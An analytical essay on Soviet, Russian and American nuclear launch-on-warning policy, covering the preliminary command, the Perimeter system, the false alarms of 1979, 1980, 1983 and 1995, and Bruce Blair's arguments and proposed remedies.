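Korobushin's figures also make the Soviet disadvantage against ICBMs look smaller than Podvig suggests. American radars could report an ICBM attack 15 to 18 minutes before impact, only one to four minutes earlier than Soviet radars could. Missiles based closer to Moscow were a greater problem. Kataev told Hines that the Pershing II missiles the United States deployed in Europe from 1983 could not reach most Soviet missile fields, and that their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. Such an attack could kill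 the people who had to give the launch order but leave the silos intact.

### The preliminary command

The Soviet procedure allowed leaders to prepare a response before they were sure of an attack. In Podvig's reconstruction, which draws heavily on the work of the retired missile officer Valery Yarynich, it had five steps:

1. Satellites or radars raise an alarm, and the system classifies it, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. The command centres of the early-warning army and the air defence forces assess it and inform the General Staff, although some alarms may go all the way up automatically.
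2. If the General Staff considers the alarm valid, its duty officer sets up a conference call. This probably has to include the president (in Soviet times the General Secretary), the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If the leaders agree, they send a preliminary command from portable terminals called Cheget, the Russian "nuclear suitcases". Ryabikhin writes that at least two of the three terminals must transmit a code.
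4. The General Staff waits for confirmation, which would normally be the detection of nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
5. The leaders decide whether to give the launch order. They might choose not to retaliate against a single missile, or even a single explosion, if it looked like an accident.

In peacetime the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command enables them to do so but doesn't launch any missiles, so leaders could send it when a warning was uncertain and use the remaining minutes to find out more. An American president had no such intermediate step for ICBMs.

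Podvig concedes that the system could also have launched on warning if the leaders had not waited for explosions. He thinks this would have been extremely risky and that they had little reason to do it. Korobushin's testimony suggests that some of the officers who ran the system expected the leaders to launch on warning. No available document shows whether Podvig or Korobushin was right about what the leaders intended.

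### Perimeter

If leaders wait for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch, the first ones could kill them before they give the order. Perimeter, a backup communication system that entered service in 1986, was meant to deal with this danger. A preliminary command authorizes a reserve command post to order a launch, but only if its crew confirm nuclear explosions and establish that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone. Command missiles then broadcast the launch order by radio directly to the silos. The system reduces the pressure on leaders to fire early, since their deaths would not prevent retaliation.

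The Moscow Times (2020) repeated reports that Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "dead hand", would trigger missile launches automatically. Soviet witnesses disagreed about whether it was automatic. Korobushin said sensors for light, radioactivity and pressure would set off the command missiles without anyone pushing a button, but the system stayed off except in a crisis. Colonel General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviet Union had explored automatic triggers but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable.

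In a 1985 Central Committee document that supports Danilevich's account, Oleg Belyakov complained that officials had neglected a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which the leadership would switch on in a crisis after notifying the adversary. Podvig concludes that the idea lacked support and that the command system never worked this way. The document is good evidence that no automatic system existed in 1985 but weaker evidence about later years, and Korobushin was speaking in 1992. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Ryabikhin mentions unconfirmed reports that Perimeter's central component uses artificial intelligence software.

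### The alarms of 1983 and 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at the Soviet satellite-warning centre south of Moscow reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. Relations were tense because NATO was preparing to deploy new American missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that he thought the alarm was false. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), the two countries "narrowly avoided fighting a nuclear war", and NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* suggests that Petrov may have prevented one.

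Petrov judged the alarm false because he didn't expect a surprise attack and thought a real one would involve many more missiles. The satellites were also new and unreliable, and the visual images from their sensors showed no launch. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

Podvig agrees that Petrov made the right call but doubts that he prevented a war. The alarm seems to have reached the General Staff automatically, and staff at several command centres above Petrov's would have assessed it. Even if they had all believed it, under the usual procedure the leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command. Korobushin's account also makes an immediate launch unlikely. He said that the military didn't treat an attack as confirmed until radar had tracked it, and in 1983 there were no missiles for radar to track.

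A less famous false alarm is a better test of how Soviet officers treated warnings, because it came from a radar. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program during an official visit without telling his superiors. The simulated attack from China appeared as real at every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, until the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Nobody had started the launch procedure, which is reassuring, though a single case can't show what officers would have done in a crisis.

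Podvig's reassessment of 1983 depends on leaders following the procedure under pressure. Kataev recalled that his department regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept staff on duty overnight. Officials who thought this way might have been less sceptical of a warning than Petrov was. The preliminary command would also have been risky, because it would have given a reserve command post conditional authority to launch, and American intelligence might have noticed the change in readiness.

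The second alarm came on 25 January 1995, when scientists in northern Norway launched a Black Brant XII rocket to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 kilometres, within view of a Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators, and the rocket was larger than any previously fired from the site. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear suitcase to confer with military leaders. In the standard account, he was considering whether to retaliate.

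Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the suitcase that day. No knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed it, and some evidence, including a message from Blair to Podvig in 2014, suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Even if the conference took place, there is no account of the leaders sending the preliminary command, and a single rocket looked little like an American first strike.

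The Norwegian rocket probably brought Russia nowhere near a launch in 1995, but there is still some reason for concern. Unlike the 1983 alarm, the 1995 alarm came from radar, and the information apparently reached a command centre in Moscow. Russia's command system was also deteriorating, which made it less able to recognise a mistake. In a paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, Blair reported that many of the country's warning radars had stopped working or suffered power cuts, and that technical safeguards against unauthorised launch had weakened.

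### What Russia has declared

Russia has been more explicit about launching on warning than the Soviet Union was. In October 2018, Vladimir Putin said that Russia would retaliate "only when we become convinced that there is an incoming attack" on its territory, and that this would happen "within seconds" (Krepon, *Weapons of Last Resort*, 2018). The National Security Archive took the statement as strong evidence of a launch-on-warning posture. It can also mean that Russia would not strike first. Putin did not say whether leaders would wait for an explosion before retaliating.

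The doctrine that Putin approved in June 2020 listed "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies among the conditions in which Russia might use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 he approved a revision that added "reliable data on the massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", a phrase that covers aircraft, cruise missiles and other weapons. Neither clause requires the attacking weapons to be nuclear. The revision also lowered the threshold for a nuclear response to a conventional attack, from a threat to the state's existence to a "critical" threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.

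Podvig accepts that these clauses allow a launch based on warning data alone. He thinks they may be meant mainly to make an attacker uncertain, and that the actual procedure has probably stayed much the same because the conditions that shaped it have not changed. Russia's geography is the same, but American missiles are far more accurate than they were in the 1970s, so one of his original reasons for ride-out has weakened. Dvorkin wrote in 2015, before the doctrine mentioned missile-launch data, that Russia still planned for launch on warning. Russia had just lost its warning satellites at the time, so any such decision would have depended on radar.

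Little is known about how far Russian forces have put the declared policy into practice. In February 2022, three days after announcing the invasion of Ukraine, Putin ordered the strategic forces to higher readiness (Podvig, *The limits of nuclear threats*, 2026). The General Staff can probably raise readiness before leaders send a preliminary command, so the order is not evidence of a move towards launch on warning.

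The 2024 text was still Russia's doctrine in early December 2026, when *Россия расширила условия ядерной доктрины* (Savenko, 2026) compared it with the earlier version and noted that the decision to use nuclear weapons remains with the president. In November, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, had argued that NATO and Ukraine had already crossed the threshold for a pre-emptive nuclear strike (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*). He was interpreting the existing doctrine and discussing pre-emption, not launch on warning. A few days earlier, Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had signed a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (Xinhua, 2026, *Full text*). They agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks but made no commitment about when they would launch.

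## False alarms, Bruce Blair and the argument over hair-trigger alert

Historians know more about the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 than about the Soviet ones, because officials wrote detailed accounts within days and archives have since released many of them. The alarms came from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian organisation. NORAD processed warning data inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado and passed the results to Strategic Air Command (SAC), to the Pentagon's command post and to a backup post in Maryland.

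When the data looked threatening, officers at these posts could hold three levels of conference call. In a missile display conference, duty officers compared what they saw. A threat assessment conference added higher-ranking people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and its participants could order steps to protect aircraft and command posts. A missile attack conference brought in the president. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. Only four alarms in that period led to a threat assessment conference, and no alarm had ever led to a missile attack conference.

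### November 1979 and June 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400 missiles. According to Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the pattern matched an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and silos, and it appeared at all four command posts. Ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

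The attack was a simulation that had got into the live warning system. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the simulation was part of a software test on NORAD's computers, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers had reported instead that someone had loaded the wrong training tape.

SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors, which exposed the error. In an account forwarded by Odom (1979) in *NORAD False Alarm*, Harold Brown told Carter that officers had noticed anomalies within a minute. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines. The officers dismissed the warning in less than six minutes, although the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces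 had gone to a higher alert, while Kimball (2019) wrote that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had a motive to reassure the president, but his account is more detailed and dates from the same month. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, Carter wrote on Brown's memorandum that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately".

The next serious alarm, on 3 June 1980, lasted longer. At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and soon 200. In less than two minutes SAC ordered its alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, describes what followed. Six minutes after the first report, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes later the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and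 then 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, while the president's command aircraft taxied into position but stayed on the ground. The threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the alarm began.

Three days later the error returned while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the cause. Some bomber crews started their engines again, and SAC stood them down after 17 minutes.

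Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in a device that prepared NORAD's messages. To test its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed an attack. Officers at the other posts also saw that the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed from post to post. NORAD later changed the format of the test messages and began to monitor its outgoing messages.

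Brown had found "considerable reassurance" in the way people handled the November alarm. In June he told Carter that the new incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system", and he worried that officers might start to ignore real warnings. Hart and Goldwater praised the officers but also asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack that began amid the same confusion.

### The call to Brzezinski

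The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA. He wrote in 1996 that William Odom had woken Zbigniew Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. Odom then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, since he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

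The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this episode to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the documents much better. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and lasted half an hour, long enough for three calls, and the false counts of 200 and 2,020 missiles add up to roughly the number Brzezinski remembered. Odom also wrote that he monitored that night's conference call and found it "eerie". The main evidence for November is Gates's explanation that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer. Gates probably attached the cause of the November alarm to the story of the June one.

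If the call did come on 3 June, it shows a weakness that the official accounts play down. The count of 2,020 appeared at SAC six minutes into the alarm, after NORAD had told SAC that it saw no missiles. The president's adviser would therefore have heard the larger number when officers already had good reason to doubt it.

The alarms also worried Moscow. On 14 November 1979 Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the first one was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom dismissed the complaint in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* as the start of a propaganda campaign, but the State Department's Soviet specialist, Marshall Shulman, thought it reasonable. He wrote that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. In 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces reacting to a false alarm and start an alert of their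 own. A defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

### Bruce Blair's argument

Blair left the Minuteman force in 1974 and spent most of his career studying how leaders would control nuclear weapons in a war. He directed a classified study of the American command system for the Office of Technology Assessment, then published *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) and *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993). He later helped found Global Zero, and he campaigned against launch on warning until his death in 2020.

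Blair's argument starts with the vulnerability of the command system. Deterrence theory assumed that each side could absorb an attack and then retaliate, but Blair (2014) argued in *MAD Fiction* that neither side could risk waiting, because a small number of warheads could have killed its leaders or cut them off from their forces. The Pentagon's 1981 study of the command system supports him on this point.

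Blair argued that this weakness pushed planners towards firing early. In his view, SAC relied so heavily on launch on warning to destroy its main targets that presidents could no longer realistically ride out an attack. Yet he also thought launch on warning was impractical, because submarine missiles might destroy Washington before anyone could reach the president. If waiting looked hopeless and launching on warning looked unreliable, planners had a reason to prefer striking first in a crisis, and Blair believed that planners on both sides did prefer it.

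Early launch also changes the president's decision, because warning officers and commanders work through checklists and everyone expects the president to approve retaliation within minutes. Blair called this "jamming" the president. General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, similarly described the system as "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch". Butler had run the system himself, so his account is strong evidence of this pressure, though it doesn't show that a president would have given in.

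Blair concluded that false alarms were much more dangerous than officials admitted. By 2018, he was arguing that the problem had grown because there were more missile launches to track and it was harder to tell which were threatening. He wrote that presidents had been notified of possible attacks several times over the previous decade or so, although even the worst Cold War alarms had not reached a president. He added that in some emergency conferences, none of the president's main advisers had joined in time, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

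### How rare errors add up

A small risk can become substantial if people run it often enough. Let q be the chance that one serious false alarm leads to a mistaken launch, and n the number of such alarms. The chance of at least one mistaken launch is then:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose there are two serious false alarms a year for 40 years, or 80 in all. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a launch, the chance of at least one launch over the whole period is 7.7 percent. At 1 in 100 it is 55 percent, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 0.8 percent. Much of the dispute between Blair and his critics is about the chance per alarm, which nobody can measure because no false alarm has led to a launch. Even 80 harmless alarms would be weak evidence about whether that chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

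The value of q also varies from one alarm to another. A false warning is easier to believe during a crisis, because an attack is more likely then. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied the incidents of 1979 and 1980, argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if relations with Moscow had been worse, or if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time.

A second example shows why independent sensors matter. Suppose that satellites and radars each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing a false attack in any ten-minute period. Each system would then show about five false attacks a year. If their errors are independent, both will show one in the same period about once in 1,900 years. But if one in every hundred of these errors has a shared cause that affects both systems, both will show a false attack at the same time about once in 19 years.

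The real alarms included both kinds of error. The false report that woke Odom in October 1979 came from one of three West Coast radars. Odom wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the radar had indicated a launch "with high confidence". Hart and Goldwater traced that alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit, an error that a different kind of sensor could expose. The November simulation entered the computers that combined data from many sensors and supplied all four command posts. The false attack therefore looked the same at each post, and the matching displays did not confirm one another. The direct sensor feeds gave officers an independent check.

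### The replies to Blair

People did catch the errors. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had "in no way" brought the United States close to nuclear war, and that starting the bombers' engines was a sensible precaution. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* uses their findings to dispute the claim that false warnings nearly led to war. All three are right about 1980, when the alarms never led to a missile attack conference, let alone an order to launch. But Blair was concerned about a more convincing alarm during a crisis, when the president would be on the call and under pressure to act, and the alarms of 1979 and 1980 are weak evidence of how that would end.

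Defenders also point out that only the president can order a launch. Blair thought civilian control was one of the system's great strengths, but it doesn't help if the president is the person under pressure. It was also incomplete during the Cold War, because presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave some commanders advance instructions. Blair wrote that the government cut back these arrangements when the Cold War ended.

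Officials dispute the phrase "hair-trigger alert", which critics use for keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes. They point out that a gun with a hair trigger can go off by accident, while launching a Minuteman requires a valid order and coded messages, and a president can decline to give the order. The objection is fair, but it does not address Butler's point about the pressure on the person giving the order.

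Blair argued that prompt launch is not needed to deter an attack on the silos, because submarines already deter one and their crews can wait months for orders. His argument is persuasive as long as submarines stay hidden and leaders can still communicate with them. An advance in submarine detection would strengthen the case for keeping missiles that can launch quickly.

The most serious objection to de-alerting, which means making weapons slower to launch, is that in a crisis each side might race to put its missiles back on alert before the other did. Precautionary preparations could look like the start of an attack, and the side that finished first might be tempted to strike. The danger is greatest when a country depends on missiles that an enemy can destroy before they are ready. A country with enough submarines at sea could lose the race and still retaliate, which is why Blair wanted to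 rely on them.

### Four remedies

Planners could remove launch under attack from the war plan and train commanders to wait. This would cost little and would reduce the pressure on the president without any changes to the missiles. But other countries could not verify the change, and a later president could reverse it. It would also do little to prevent an unauthorised launch, because the missiles would still be ready to fire.

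Physical changes would do more to reduce that risk. Crews could open safety switches inside the silos, which they would have to close by hand before a launch, or remove the warheads and store them elsewhere. These steps could delay a launch by hours to weeks. Blair's concern about hackers is another reason for such changes. He reported that a Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found a way for outsiders to take over a radio transmitter that sent launch orders to submarines. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately obey an unexpected order. The Air Force did not do the same for Minuteman crews, because a surprise attack might destroy their missiles during the delay. The drawback of physical de-alerting is that countries might race to reverse it.

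By 2018 Blair wanted to eliminate the silo missiles. Without them, the president would no longer have the strongest reason to fire before an attack arrived, and there would be no ICBMs to rush back onto alert. An enemy would no longer need to attack hundreds of silos to destroy most of the American force. Supporters of ICBMs value that burden on an attacker, while critics object that the silos draw nuclear strikes onto American soil.

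The fourth remedy is a command system that can survive an attack, so that retaliation can wait. Odom recommended this in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, days after the June alarms. He wanted the United States to be able to absorb a large attack and respond "at a time of our choosing", rather than in the five or ten minutes that NORAD's warning would allow. This remedy addresses the weakness at the start of Blair's argument, and it would make each of the other remedies safer. But it is expensive, it is hard to prove in advance that it would work, and better communications would not protect silos from accurate warheads. Blair thought it should take priority over new missiles and bombers.

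### American alert policy since 1991

The largest change in alert levels came quickly and without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took U.S. bombers off alert, along with 450 older Minuteman missiles that were due for retirement. A week later Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stand down about 500 ICBMs. These moves showed that the two countries could reduce alert levels together, although Bush kept the newer Minuteman missiles and the submarines at sea ready to fire.

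Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in 1994 to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. Blair dismissed this as superficial, because crews could restore the targets almost at once. By his account the agreement did not add "a single second" to the time needed to launch.

As a presidential candidate in May 2000, George W. Bush promised to take as many weapons as possible off "high-alert, hair-trigger status". In office he retired the 50 deployed MX missiles but left the Minuteman force on alert. Barack Obama also criticised the alert posture as a candidate. In 2013 he directed the Pentagon to rely less on launch under attack and to look for ways to give a president more time, but the same guidance kept the option and the readiness it required. Blair complained in 2018 that exercises still put commanders and presidents under the old time pressure.

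The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review rejected de-alerting because it could leave missiles exposed and force a rush to restore them to alert in a crisis. The Biden administration's 2022 review said that the United States could still launch during an attack but did not rely on doing so, a position close to the one Carter signed in 1980. Trump's November 2026 declaration with Putin and Xi made no commitment to lower alert levels.

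China may also be moving towards launch on warning. The Pentagon reported in 2021 that China intended to adopt this posture as it built new missile silos, and has since described Chinese work on what it calls an "early warning counterstrike".
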